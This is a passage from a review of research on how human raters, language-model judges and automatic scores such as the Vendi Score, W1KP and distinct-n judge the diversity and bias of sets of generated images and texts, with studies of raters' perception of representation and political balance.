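Mistakes by the raters also lower the match. If the raters were right 78% of the time, as on the reference sets, and their errors were unrelated to the score's, a 65% match would mean that the score was right about 77% of the time. If the raters were always right, the score would be right 65% of the time. Its actual accuracy is probably between these two figures, because the researchers used the most common answer from several raters, which should be more accurate than a single rater's.

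The Vendi Score was less reliable for identifying ties. Given one comparison that raters had called equal and one that they hadn't, the researchers could use the difference in scores to identify the equal one less than 60% of the time, whichever embedding they used. A small difference in Vendi Scores is therefore poor evidence that people would find two sets equally varied.

The main difficulty is that an ordinary image embedding mixes every attribute together. The researchers tried to focus it on one attribute by giving a network each image with a question, such as what colour the object was. Relevant questions gave no consistent advantage over an irrelevant one, "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", so the network seems to have largely ignored the question.

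One of the image networks, Inception, did poorly on the reference sets but was among the best at matching raters' comparisons of real models. The researchers attribute this to the way real models usually lack diversity: they repeat nearly the same picture, which Inception detects easily. It does worse when the background changes but the animal stays the same. A Vendi Score is therefore somewhat useful to a developer looking for near-copies, but checking whether a model varies the animals requires a more specific measure.

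Errors in single comparisons can also cancel out when someone ranks models over many prompts. In the researchers' main ranking test, none of the three versions of the score reversed a conclusion from the human ratings, although they differed in which smaller gaps were significant.

### Similarity between pairs

In *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed W1KP, a measure based on how different two images look. It calculates the distance between the embeddings of each pair of images in a set, converts each distance to a percentile, and averages the percentiles. The researchers then looked for the cut-off points that best matched human grades of similarity.

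For 500 prompts and each of three image models, three workers graded how similar two images from the same prompt were. The researchers merged the top two of five grades and took the median of the three workers' grades. W1KP matched that median 78% of the time. Human graders averaged 80% on the same measure, so there was little room to do better. Always choosing the most common grade would have matched about 40% of the time.

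In a separate test, five workers saw a reference image and chose which of two other images was more like it. W1KP's distance measure matched the majority choice 75–78% of the time, depending on the image model. Even a perfect measure could have matched only about 80% of the individual choices, because the workers often disagreed with one another.

The 78% match is evidence that W1KP can grade how similar two pictures are. It is weak evidence about sets, since nobody in these tests judged a set, and it can't be compared directly with the Vendi Score's 65%. People may not judge a set by averaging over its pairs. For example, a rater who notices two almost identical pictures in a set of eight might call the whole set repetitive, even though they are only one of its 28 pairs.

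W1KP's method of averaging over pairs can also rank sets differently from the Vendi Score, even when both use perfect similarities. If the distance between two dogs is 1 when their breeds differ and 0 when they match, W1KP's average is the Simpson index with its correction for small samples, while the Vendi Score is based on entropy. The two methods therefore rank two of the earlier sets of dogs in opposite orders, as the Simpson index and entropy did. The set split 5–1–1–1 has a W1KP average of 0.64 and a Vendi Score of 2.9, and the set split 4–3–1 has an average of 0.68 and a Vendi Score of 2.6.

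Tang and colleagues also measured how many images a model could produce from one prompt, on average, before the two most alike reached the "high similarity" grade. The number was 10–50 for Imagen and 50–200 for Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3. A rater who sees eight images at a time would usually miss this kind of repetition.

### Choosing what a measure counts

The network behind an automatic measure partly determines which differences count. Ibarrola and Grace (2024), in *Measuring Diversity in Co-Creative Image Generation*, compared two measures that use the same formula but different networks. One uses Inception, which learned to classify photographs. The other uses CLIP, which learned to place images and text with similar meanings close together. Both estimate entropy from how widely a set's embeddings scatter:

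$$H_K = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ln\left(2\pi e\,\lambda_j\right)$$

Here λ₁ is the variance of the embeddings in the direction in which they vary most, λ₂ is the variance in the next most variable direction, and so on up to K directions. The full version uses every dimension of the embedding (2,048 for Inception and 512 for CLIP) and needs more images than there are dimensions. Using only the K largest variances lets the formula work with smaller sets.

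The researchers generated pictures of five things, including a canoe, a dog and a coffee mug. Some sets placed the object in 45 likely locations, others in 45 absurd ones, and others kept the location the same but used 45 artistic styles. The absurd locations scored highest on both the Inception and CLIP measures. The changes of style scored about as high on the Inception measure but lower on the CLIP measure, apparently because CLIP gives more weight to what a picture shows than to how it looks. A developer who picks one of these networks is therefore also picking a vaguely defined attribute by which to measure diversity.

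These tests used 20 directions and 30 images at a time. The DeepMind raters saw sets of eight images, which can vary in at most seven directions, so the same setting can't score those sets. Ibarrola and Grace had no human judgments to compare their scores with. They were designing a study to collect them, and describe deciding exactly what to ask people as a key challenge. The reference sets of flowers show why, since raters who hear only the word "diverse" may think of style, content or both.

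*Measuring What Matters Beyond Text* (2026) uses a version of CLIP entropy to penalise summaries that contain several near-identical pictures, but cautions that the measure is only a proxy for what people regard as visual diversity. This version converts the variances to fractions of their total before calculating entropy. If the variances are taken around the set's average, as is usual, this discards the overall size of the differences between pictures. Several near-copies that differ slightly in many ways could then score as high as several very different pictures.

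Another approach is to model how people use a grid of images. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (Arabzadeh, Diaz and He, 2024) assumes that someone looking for ideas views the most eye-catching pictures first and gets less from a picture that resembles one already seen. Accounting for each of viewing order, variety and eye-catching features brought automatic scores closer to people's preferences between grids. But people can prefer a grid because its pictures suit the prompt better, so a score that matches their preferences doesn't necessarily measure diversity.

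*Generalized People Diversity* (Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) presents a ranking method for pictures of people that is meant to match human perceptions of diversity without labels for particular attributes. Labels are expensive, and earlier work usually covered only one or two attributes. But because the method learns from raters' general impressions, it may also learn whatever they happened to mean by diversity.

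*GRADE* instead starts from a named attribute, such as the shape of a cookie. It estimates how often each shape appears, then divides the entropy of those shares by the highest possible value. Its agreement with human evaluation was over 90%, but the Vendi Score's 65% came from a different test. *GRADE* also shows developers which shapes dominate, unlike a single score based on embeddings.

AI models that accept both images and text can follow the same instructions as human raters. Albuquerque and colleagues gave several Gemini models the reference sets of eight and told them to count the values of the named attribute and ignore everything else. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate than the human raters. The model and the raters differed mainly on building styles, and the researchers suggest that judging these depends heavily on a rater's cultural background. Even a careful rater will miscount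 the styles if they can't tell Romanesque from Gothic.

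## Judging diversity in sets of texts and lists

People can't compare texts at a glance as they can a grid of pictures, and two answers that share almost no words can make the same point. People are good at noticing when several short answers repeat one idea, and in the best-known test they did this better than automatic measures. They find it harder to judge variety separately from quality. The newest evidence comes from very few raters.

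### Different words and different ideas

Researchers distinguish diversity of wording, which they often call form, from diversity of content. The table shows two sets of answers to the question "Why was Sam late?"

| Different content, similar wording | Same content, different wording |
|---|---|
| Sam missed the bus. | Sam missed the bus. |
| Sam missed the alarm. | His bus left without him. |
| Sam missed the turning. | He reached the stop too late. |

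The set on the left gives three explanations and the set on the right gives one. A common automatic measure, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-word sequences by the total number of such sequences. For single words, the left set scores 6/12, or 0.50, and the right set scores 13/15, or 0.87. The right set's wording is more varied, but a developer who wanted a range of explanations and relied on this score would pick the wrong set.

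AI writing can be as diverse as human writing in meaning but less diverse in style. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The average distance between essays was almost identical when the embeddings represented meaning (0.825 for people and 0.824 for models). When they represented style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. The similar result for meaning is weaker evidence than it looks, because both groups wrote about the same range of topics. That range would make the essays differ in meaning even if every essay on a given topic made the same argument.

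### Sets written to be varied or repetitive

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) is the usual starting point for research on how people judge the diversity of texts. Tevet and Berant paid online workers to write reference sets. Each worker saw a Reddit comment, the first four sentences of a story, or the first three words of a line of film dialogue, and wrote five continuations that differed as much as possible in content and structure. The same worker then chose one of the five and rephrased it five times without changing its content. This produced 100 varied sets and 100 repetitive ones for each of the three tasks. Ten other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5.

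The table shows how many sets each method grouped correctly using a single cut-off score. Sentence-BERT is a neural network that turns sentences into embeddings.

| Method | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completed lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten raters | 95% | 81% | 89% |
| Sentence-BERT | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |

Distinct-n did better than chance because new ideas usually involve new words. To remove that clue, the researchers selected sets in which distinct-n did not help distinguish the two groups. Raters still classified 85–94% of a sample of these sets correctly, so they must have been judging more than wording.

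These figures are for the average of ten ratings, with the cut-off chosen to give the best result, so a single rater would do worse. The test also used only extreme sets, like the reference sets of flowers, which made the task easier. Each set had either five different ideas or one idea repeated five times, so the test doesn't show whether raters can tell four ideas from three.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) also reports that the repetitive sets among those selected tend to rephrase a specific, dramatic ending, which is harder for a language model to predict than the typical ending in a varied set. The repetitive and varied sets therefore differ in how unusual their content is as well as in how many ideas they contain. If raters mistake unusual content for diversity, the repetitive sets would have been harder to recognise, and the raters' scores would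 understate their ability.

Asking specifically about content made little difference to accuracy (94%, 83% and 88%), whereas naming the attribute helped raters of images a lot. People who read short answers probably take "diverse" to mean diverse in content without being told. Asking about wording worked less well. The workers had tried to vary the wording in both groups, so ratings of wording should have been similar. Yet those ratings still put 79% of the sets of replies in the right group, compared with 67% for distinct-n, which measures only wording. The raters' impression of the content probably affected their ratings of wording, and Tevet and Berant conclude that people aren't very good at judging the two separately.

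In a different test, models wrote sets of ten responses at different temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words. Raters followed temperature less closely than distinct-n did. For completed lines, the rank correlation with temperature was 0.79 for the raters and 0.91 for distinct-n. Tevet and Berant take this as a sign that temperature mostly changes wording, in which case the raters were right not to follow it closely. In one of their examples, a model repeatedly ended a story with "It was a fire" at a low temperature, while some of its endings at a high temperature made no sense.

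### How poor writing affects the ratings

Nonsense makes a set more varied in one sense, but raters may still rate the set's diversity low. In a pilot with graduate students, Tevet and Berant noticed that people gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor quality. They don't report the size of the effect. In the main study, they had workers rate the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. Workers also wrote their own response before rating, which ensured that they had read the context.

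The same problem may have affected a more recent comparison. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained a model to write stories that differ in genre, tone, style and names. They compared their method, DivLM, with two others, DQO and DDPO. Three people read sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts and rated every set from 1 to 5 for quality and for diversity. The automatic scores in the table come from a larger test with 100 prompts and ten stories per prompt. The label score is based on a language model's labels for genre, tone and style and on the names in each story. Cosine distance is the average distance between the stories' embeddings.

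| Method | Quality, rated by people | Diversity, rated by people | Diversity, label score | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivLM | 4.02 | 3.87 | 0.705 | 0.226 |
| DDPO | 1.79 | 2.95 | 0.638 | 0.236 |
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 | 0.380 | 0.135 |

DDPO's stories were bad, and fewer than 2% of them were complete. DDPO is 79% of the way from DQO up to DivLM on the label score, but only 12% of the way in the human ratings. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that people are reluctant to call a set of poor stories diverse, even if the stories differ.

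That is plausible and fits the earlier pilot, but the raters may also have judged the sets correctly. Stories that break off have no endings to compare, and readers may care more about plot than about the four features in the label score. The researchers had also trained DivLM to raise that score, which gave it an advantage. A better test would add spelling and grammar mistakes to half of the sets in a group and leave the plots alone. If the diversity ratings fell for those sets, quality would be the only likely cause.

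The 30 prompts are enough to support some of the human results. If the difference between two methods' ratings varied across prompts with a standard deviation of one point, the average difference over 30 prompts would have a standard error of 0.18. DivLM's lead of 0.92 over DDPO would be about five times that, while DDPO's lead of 0.13 over DQO could easily be due to chance. With only three raters, it is also hard to know whether other readers would be as strict about unfinished stories.

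A developer might reasonably want a diversity rating to ignore variety that comes from broken text, but then a low rating could mean that the stories were either repetitive or badly written. Collecting a separate quality rating helps distinguish the two. An automatic measure is unlikely to replace that quality rating, since *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found none that correlated strongly with people's judgments of stories.

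### Sorting answers instead of rating them

Another method is to have people group answers that express the same idea and then count the groups. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) used this method to check its automatic measure. The answers were creative hypotheses about odd observations, such as stars vanishing from the sky one by one. Three annotators sorted ten batches of 20 answers, two batches from each of five sources, without knowing the source. They could make as many groups as they liked.

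| Source of the answers | Average number of groups | Embedding measure, relative to people alone | Share of word pairs that are different |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 7.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 1.83 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Ten other models with varied personas | 7.17 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| People who saw ideas from GPT-5.4 | 7.67 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| People who saw ideas from the ten models | 8.50 | 1.05 | 0.89 |

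Only the second row describes output sets in the sense used here. Twenty answers from GPT-5.4 contained about two ideas.

The annotators' counts correlated at 0.81 on average, but with only ten batches, a correlation of 0.81 between two annotators has a rough 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.95. The GPT-5.4 batches also account for much of the correlation. If two annotators both found about two groups in those batches and nearly eight in the others, their counts would still correlate at about 0.81 even if they otherwise varied independently with a standard deviation of 1.1 groups. The result is good evidence that people can recognise a model that keeps repeating itself, but weak evidence that they agree on whether a batch contains seven ideas or eight.

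The same caution applies to the automatic measures. The embedding measure correlated with the average count at 0.98, but its rank correlation of 0.92 is more informative, because ranks limit the influence of the two extreme GPT-5.4 batches. A measure that put those two last and ordered the other eight at random would have an average rank correlation of about 0.48 with the annotators. The embedding measure did much better, so it must have captured some of the differences among the other eight. The Vendi Score, described earlier for images, did equally well. The share of different word pairs reached only 0.39, so it apparently detected little beyond the extreme repetition.

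Sorting has some advantages over a rating from 1 to 5. It leaves a record of which answers the annotator treated as the same, which a researcher can check. Writing quality should also matter less, because a clumsy sentence still belongs with the others that express its idea, although Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this. Sorting may also work for larger sets. Tevet and Berant found that people had trouble rating more than ten responses, while Nguyen and colleagues' annotators sorted 20 hypotheses of about a sentence each. Annotators who can move answers around on a screen also depend less on their memory of the early ones.

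The groups also show how evenly the answers are spread among the ideas. Nguyen and colleagues used only the number of groups, but anyone who keeps the groups can also calculate the Simpson index.

The main difficulty is deciding how similar two answers must be to share a group. One annotator might group "a cloud of dust is hiding the stars" with "a sheet of dark matter is hiding the stars", while another separates them. An annotator who makes finer distinctions will report more groups in every batch. The correlation between annotators' counts doesn't measure this difference, because adding two to all of one person's counts leaves it unchanged. The differences cancel out when the same annotators sort every batch, but not when different people sort the outputs of different models.

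No one in these studies both rated and sorted the same texts, so the evidence doesn't establish which method is more accurate.

### Language models as judges

Human judgments are expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to rate the sets. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested this with sets of four sentences, each describing an ordinary situation using the same few words, such as "dog", "park" and "walk". They showed GPT-4o two sets in random order and asked which was more diverse, and it chose the second set 87% of the time. They therefore had it score each set five times on a scale of 1 to 5 and compared the averages.

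Five people with linguistic training then chose the more diverse set in 70 pairs. GPT-4o's choice matched theirs 80.6% of the time on average. The people agreed with one another only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they chose the first and second sets about equally often, any two of them agreed on about 72% of the pairs on average. If each pair also has a right answer, and each person misses it independently at the same rate, even a perfect judge would match them only about 84% of the time. GPT-4o was close to that limit, so a better judge would have had little room to score higher.

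The researchers then used GPT-4o's ratings as the standard for 12 automatic measures. Those based on embeddings agreed with the ratings in 72–81% of pairs in the main test. Self-BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the sentences share, agreed only about half the time. It agreed in 64–74% of pairs for sensible sentences, but in only 28–43% for nonsense and scrambled sentences, which is worse than chance. Scrambling the words of similar sentences removes the sequences they share, so self-BLEU scores the result as highly diverse.

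It is unclear how far people would agree with GPT-4o. The researchers prompted it not to count nonsense as real diversity, so the low-quality sets partly test whether a measure also excludes nonsense. People judged 70 pairs, all of high quality. The researchers dropped pairs in which GPT-4o's scores differed by less than half a point, which probably made the comparison easier. On another dataset, in which sentences explain why a statement makes no sense, self-BLEU and the embedding measures were almost equally good, at about 77%.

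A newer measure uses a language model in a different way, without asking it for an opinion. Khoriaty and colleagues measure how hard each response is to predict for a model that has already read the other responses. In a repetitive set, the earlier responses make the last one easy to predict. The score is

$$D = C \times a_n$$

where aₙ is the average surprise per byte of text in the last of n responses, over many random orders. C is a measure of how plausible each response is by itself, included to keep random text from scoring high. On Tevet and Berant's full collection of 6,000 sets, the score put 85% of the completed lines in the right group, compared with 90% for Sentence-BERT. It was further behind on replies and stories. The correction for plausibility isn't always enough, either. In one artificial test, with a model called Qwen2.5-3B making the predictions, a set of scrambled responses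 scored 0.29 and a coherent set scored 0.19.

Different language models also rate diversity differently. In *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), five models rated 95 sets of ten responses. Agreement between them (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.39 for the diversity of the sets, compared with 0.59 for the quality of single responses and 0.65 for their novelty. Gemini 3 Flash's diversity scores were, on average, 0.6 to 1.2 points higher than those of the other four models. All five scores were within a point of one another for only 39% of the sets. People had not rated these sets, so the figures don't show how accurate the models' ratings were.

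Language models seem to do better at labelling single texts than at rating whole sets. In the study of short stories, the model that labelled genre, tone and style agreed with people 90% of the time, and people agreed with one another 92% of the time. Those labels come from short lists of categories, whereas a judge who rates a whole set has to decide which differences matter and how much.

### Comparing methods and scoring single sets

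A judge can be unreliable about individual sets and still rank two methods correctly over enough prompts. Suppose a judge picks the more diverse method's set 60% of the time, with independent errors. That method has a 63% chance of winning most of the comparisons over ten prompts, and a 97% chance over 100. The measure that Khoriaty and colleagues propose, for example, misclassified 15–28% of single sets in the full collection, but its averages over 150 prompts fell at each stage of one model's training, from 0.48 for the base model to 0.28 for the finished one. Other research has found that such training reduces diversity, so the direction of the change is believable.

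Using more prompts doesn't correct errors that all favour the same method. With 1,000 stories from each method, cosine distance ranked DDPO's incoherent stories as more diverse than DivLM's, but people clearly judged DivLM's to be more diverse. If incoherent text increases the distance between embeddings, testing another thousand stories would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

A judge that rates every set generously is less of a problem. Gemini's high scores wouldn't affect a comparison of two methods if it rated both and added the same amount to each score. They would matter if one paper used Gemini, another used GPT-5.4 and a reader compared the two averages. Chen and colleagues measured how well their judges agreed on the outputs of only one method, and they point out that this can't show whether different judges would rank methods in the same order.

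### What makes an assortment seem varied

In *The Variety of an Assortment*, a 1999 marketing paper, Hoch, Bradlow and Wansink proposed that people judge an assortment's variety by how much pairs of its items differ. Their experiments broadly supported this, though each further difference between two items added less to perceived variety. This suggests that two stories that differ in genre, tone and setting will seem less than three times as different as two that differ only in genre.

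They also found that neighbouring items had more influence than items further apart. In a list of eight stories, two from each of four genres, 24 of the 28 possible pairs differ in genre, whatever the order. But only three of the seven neighbouring pairs differ if stories of the same genre are next to each other, while all seven differ if the list goes through the four genres and then repeats them in the same order. An automatic measure that averages over all pairs gives both lists the same score, but a reader may find the second list more varied.

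Hoch and colleagues found that an orderly arrangement made a set look more varied when people examined the items analytically, while a random arrangement did so when they took in the display as a whole. In *The Influence of Assortment Structure on Perceived Variety and Consumption Quantities* (2004), Kahn and Wansink reported that the effect of adding more kinds of item depended on how the assortment was organised and how evenly the kinds were represented. They also reported that people consumed more when they perceived more variety. Wansink co-wrote both papers, and their findings need independent confirmation because Cornell University concluded in 2018 that he had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data.

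Recommendation lists are closer to sets of model outputs, since software chooses the items and people often read a title or description of each. Developers of recommender systems usually measure diversity by the average similarity of all pairs in a list. In *Intra-list Similarity and Human Diversity Perceptions of Recommendations* (2022), Jesse, Bauer and Jannach compared several versions of this measure with the perceptions of more than 500 people who judged lists of films or recipes. Only some versions matched people's perceptions well, depending on the features used to calculate similarity. They advise checking a measure against people's judgments in each new application.

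Averaging the similarity of pairs may not describe how people judge the diversity of a set of texts, even when people rate the similarity themselves. Tevet and Berant had workers rate the similarity of every pair of replies in a set, then averaged the ratings. These averages had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the model's temperature, compared with 0.81 for ratings of whole sets, and cost three times as much. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the pairs came from sets of five replies and the whole sets contained ten. Still, the result gives developers little reason to pay for ratings of every pair when they can ask people about the whole set.

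## Judging whether a set is biased or balanced

To judge whether a set is biased, raters compare the share they estimate with a target distribution. Two raters who see the same share can still disagree because they have different targets, as in the earlier example of the surgeons, and they may also tolerate different gaps between share and target. A rater's background and opinions can affect both the estimate and the target. Most of the evidence for this comes from news broadcasts, photographs of work teams and political answers, and only a little from grids of images.

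### One set of engineers, three targets

Suppose a model draws 100 pictures for the prompt "engineer" and 25 of them show women. Suppose also that women hold 16% of engineering jobs, close to the US figure. The share of women in the set is far below an even split but above their share of the workforce. The user might also have asked for three-quarters of the pictures to show women, for example because they are for a poster at a girls' school.

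| Target | Women under the target | Verdict of a rater who counts 25% | Verdict of a rater who estimates 34% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 25 points too few | 16 points too few |
| Workforce | 16% | 9 points too many | 18 points too many |
| The user's wish | 75% | 50 points too few | 41 points too few |

The last column is for a rater who judges the set at a glance and rescales the share toward 50% with a slope of 0.6. This error makes the bias look smaller to someone who wants equal shares, but twice as large to someone who expects the set to match the workforce.

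Few raters know the workforce figure, so they may be estimating the target as well as the share. If a rater rescales that figure in the same way, they will believe that 27% of engineers are women. They will then judge that the set has 7 percentage points too many women, close to the true excess of 9. Telling this rater the official figure but leaving them to guess the share would make their verdict less accurate, because the two errors would no longer cancel.

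None of these targets is right for every purpose. A textbook publisher has reason to use the workforce if it wants to show the profession as it is, or equal shares if it doesn't want to discourage girls. A user's stated wish is usually the best target for that user's set, but it tests whether the model follows instructions, not what the model does without them.

The pictures raters see can also change their idea of the workforce. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) asked volunteers how many men and women worked in an occupation. Two weeks later, they showed the volunteers manipulated search results and asked again. According to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), the images accounted for 7% of the second opinions. If that means the images had a 7% weight in the new estimate, someone who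 believed that 16% of engineers were women and then saw an even set would answer about 18%. The study didn't test long-term effects, but a rater who judges hundreds of sets from one model might gradually come to see that model's shares as normal.

Telling raters which target to use may not be enough. Geerling and Chen (2024), in *Contextual Influences on Individual Targets' Perceived Contributions to Group Diversity*, showed 160 people the same 20 faces, 15 of them women. They told some participants that the faces belonged to American workers and others that they belonged to elementary school teachers, and gave each group national statistics for that population. Participants then rated how much various newcomers would add to the group's diversity. They thought White women would add less when they believed White women were overrepresented in the profession.

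In a later experiment with 216 people, the profession was mostly White women but the group shown was mostly White men. Geerling and Chen tried to direct participants' attention to only one of these facts, but the ratings didn't change. This is a good reason to ask raters only for the share and have the researcher compare it with the target, although one null result doesn't prove that such instructions never work.

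### Noticing a skew and objecting to it

A rater who doesn't call a lopsided set biased may have missed the skew, or may have seen it and thought it appropriate. In *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search*, Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues (2018) showed grids of nine images from Google to about 280 online workers in Britain, the United States and India. The workers described each grid, learned which search had produced it, and rated the results on a scale from extremely subjective to extremely objective. Images for "smart person" and "aggressive person" showed mostly men, and those for "warm person" and "anxious person" showed mostly women.

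The researchers treated any rating at or below the midpoint as a judgment that the results were not objective. By that measure, 25% of workers objected to the "smart" grid, 33% to the "warm" grid and 21% to each of the other two. Even for pictures of hot air balloons, 10% objected. Some workers who chose the midpoint may have had no opinion.

The workers then completed a questionnaire on sexism. Those with higher scores for benevolent sexism, a positive but traditional view of women, were less likely to object to the "smart" and "warm" grids. Benevolent sexism was not significantly related to objections to the other two grids, and hostile sexism was not significantly related to objections to any of the four. Otterbacher and colleagues conclude that more sexist people are less likely to recognise gender bias in image search. That conclusion is too broad, because the result appeared in only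 two of the eight combinations of sexism score and grid. They also describe the correlations in their fuller model as rather weak.

The result also doesn't show that these workers failed to see the skew. The researchers suggest that benevolent sexists would not be surprised to find men illustrating "smart", which is a difference in target. The researchers didn't ask the workers how many men were in the grid. If people with high and low scores gave the same number but different verdicts, the disagreement would have to be about the target.

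Attitudes may also affect the estimate, according to research by Ponce de Leon, Rifkin and Larrick on groups that seem threatening. In one of the six studies that the Association for Psychological Science describes, 294 people imagined a company where 25 of 100 surveyed employees were Black or gay, and estimated the percentage among all 500 staff. Those who saw the group as a greater threat to their values were more likely to answer above 25%. In another, 368 heterosexual participants learned that 30 of 100 employees were gay or had green eyes, and overestimated the percentage of gay employees more than the percentage with green eyes. The researchers compare this to a smoke alarm, which people prefer to be too sensitive because missing a fire is worse than a false alarm.

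Participants may have had a better reason for the higher estimate, since some gay employees might not say they are gay in a company survey. Underreporting can't explain the result of a further study, in which people who looked at a map of a fictitious county reported more "immigrant neighborhoods" if they had read that the immigrants' values threatened American culture. But these people may have counted as many immigrants as the other participants did, and needed fewer of them to call a neighbourhood "immigrant". None of these tasks tests whether people miscount a group whose members they can all clearly see.

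### Who makes a group diverse

Raters can agree about every person in a set and still disagree about how diverse the set is. In *Diverse According to Whom?* (2014), Bauman, Trawalter and Unzueta examined how Black, Asian and White Americans judge the same teams. According to Pacific Standard's *Diversity Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, 1,899 people saw photographs of six managers and rated how ethnically diverse the team was. One team had four White and two Black members, and another had four White and two Asian.

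The team with Asian members and the team with Black members have the same Simpson index, 0.44. Black participants rated the team with Asian members as less diverse, and Asian participants did the same for the team with Black members. Newswise's *Think Your Organization Is Diverse?* reports that White people tend to see the two as equally diverse. Each team's average rating therefore depends on who the raters are, and a developer who recruited mostly White raters might never learn that other people see one team as less diverse.

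Bauman and colleagues argue that people look for members of their own group because they worry about discrimination. In a second study, with 1,080 people, some participants first considered discrimination against their own group or another minority. Pacific Standard reports that thinking about the other minority removed the effect for both Asian Americans and African Americans. PsyPost's *What does ‘diversity’ mean to you?* (2014), a more detailed account written by the society that publishes the journal, says this happened only for Asian Americans. For African Americans, having their own group on the team mattered just as much whichever group they had considered. If that account is right, the experiment supports the explanation only for Asian Americans. The effect might also be weaker for generated pictures, since the people in them aren't real and can't discriminate against anyone.

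*The Ever-Expanding Definition of “Diversity”*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which Unzueta and colleagues gave 300 people profiles of companies that varied in race, occupation or both. Whether people called a company diverse depended on their ideology, particularly how they felt about hierarchy between groups.

Some errors are the same for everyone. In *From high compensation to perceived representation*, Davidai reports eight studies with 2,004 people in which a few highly paid women or non-White employees made a company seem more diverse than it was, regardless of the observer's own gender or race. If prominence has the same effect in pictures, one woman shown as the chief engineer could improve a set's rating more than one shown in the background, and a more varied panel of raters wouldn't correct the error. People can also overlook who is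 missing. Nguyen (2021) argues in *Exploring the Ignored*, a dissertation with five experiments and 3,234 participants, that this inflates perceived diversity.

### OpenAI's twelvefold increase

In July 2022, OpenAI announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* a change to how its image model handles prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". The company said the images would "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world’s population". In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

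The announcement doesn't give the percentage of users who said so before or after the change. If the figure compares those two percentages, the earlier one was at most 8.3%, because 12 times anything higher is more than 100%. It could have risen from 1% to 12%, or from 8% to 96%.

The word "included" is even more ambiguous. Suppose each user saw four pictures and answered yes if at least one showed a member of some underrepresented group. The chance of a yes would rise twelvefold if that group's share rose from 0.5% to 6.6%, and also if it rose from 2% to 49%. Only the second change would bring a group that makes up half the world's population close to its target.

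OpenAI also left out the number of users, their backgrounds and the exact question. Its stated target is debatable for the firefighter example, because about half the world's people are women but most firefighters are men. A user who compared the pictures with the profession could call the new set less accurate than the old one and still agree that it included people of diverse backgrounds. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a different problem, which can be checked by counting pictures. Models trained on filtered data sometimes produced more images of men and fewer of women.

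### The same broadcast, hostile to both sides

Raters usually recognise the categories of gender and race, but whether a passage favours one side of a political conflict is a matter of opinion. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. Of the students, 68 were generally pro-Israeli, 27 were generally pro-Arab and 49 had mixed or neutral views.

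| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative toward Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the programmes favoured the other. The second and third rows show that they disagreed about the shares, although they had watched the same tapes. They also seem to have used different standards, because they still differed in how biased they found the programmes after the researchers adjusted statistically for what people thought the programmes contained. A viewer who is sure that one side is right will see an even-handed account as unfair.

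The adjustment probably overstates the difference in standards, because it relies on people's rough recollections, and adjusting for an imprecise measure removes only part of the influence of what it measures. The study also can't show who was closer to the truth, because Vallone and colleagues had no independent count of the references. The neutral students' averages resembled those of the pro-Israeli students, but neutral students who knew more about the conflict were about midway between the two sides.

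It is also unclear whether partisans remembered more of the hostile passages or classified the same passages differently. The researchers doubt that labelling explains everything, since each side also expected neutral viewers to turn against it. But someone who hears an ambiguous passage as hostile may expect others to hear it that way too. Researchers could separate memory from classification by giving both sides a transcript and asking them to label each reference without relying on memory.

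The effect doesn't always appear. After the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers asked supporters of Carter and Reagan to rate newspaper and magazine articles, and found no general tendency to see bias against their own side. Few of those participants felt strongly about either candidate, and the election was over. In the Beirut study, students who rated themselves more knowledgeable about the conflict saw more bias against their own side. Choosing well-informed raters may therefore increase disagreement about political answers.

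### Equal approval from opposed sides

If opponents can't agree on what is balanced, a researcher can compare their reactions instead of asking them to judge balance. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with 7,434 Americans in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* and published the results in May 2026 as a dataset called PARETO.

They define a neutral answer as one that earns as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping the two sides' approval equal. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the average approval of answer y on each side. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, P, if no other answer raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is

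$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P}\, |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

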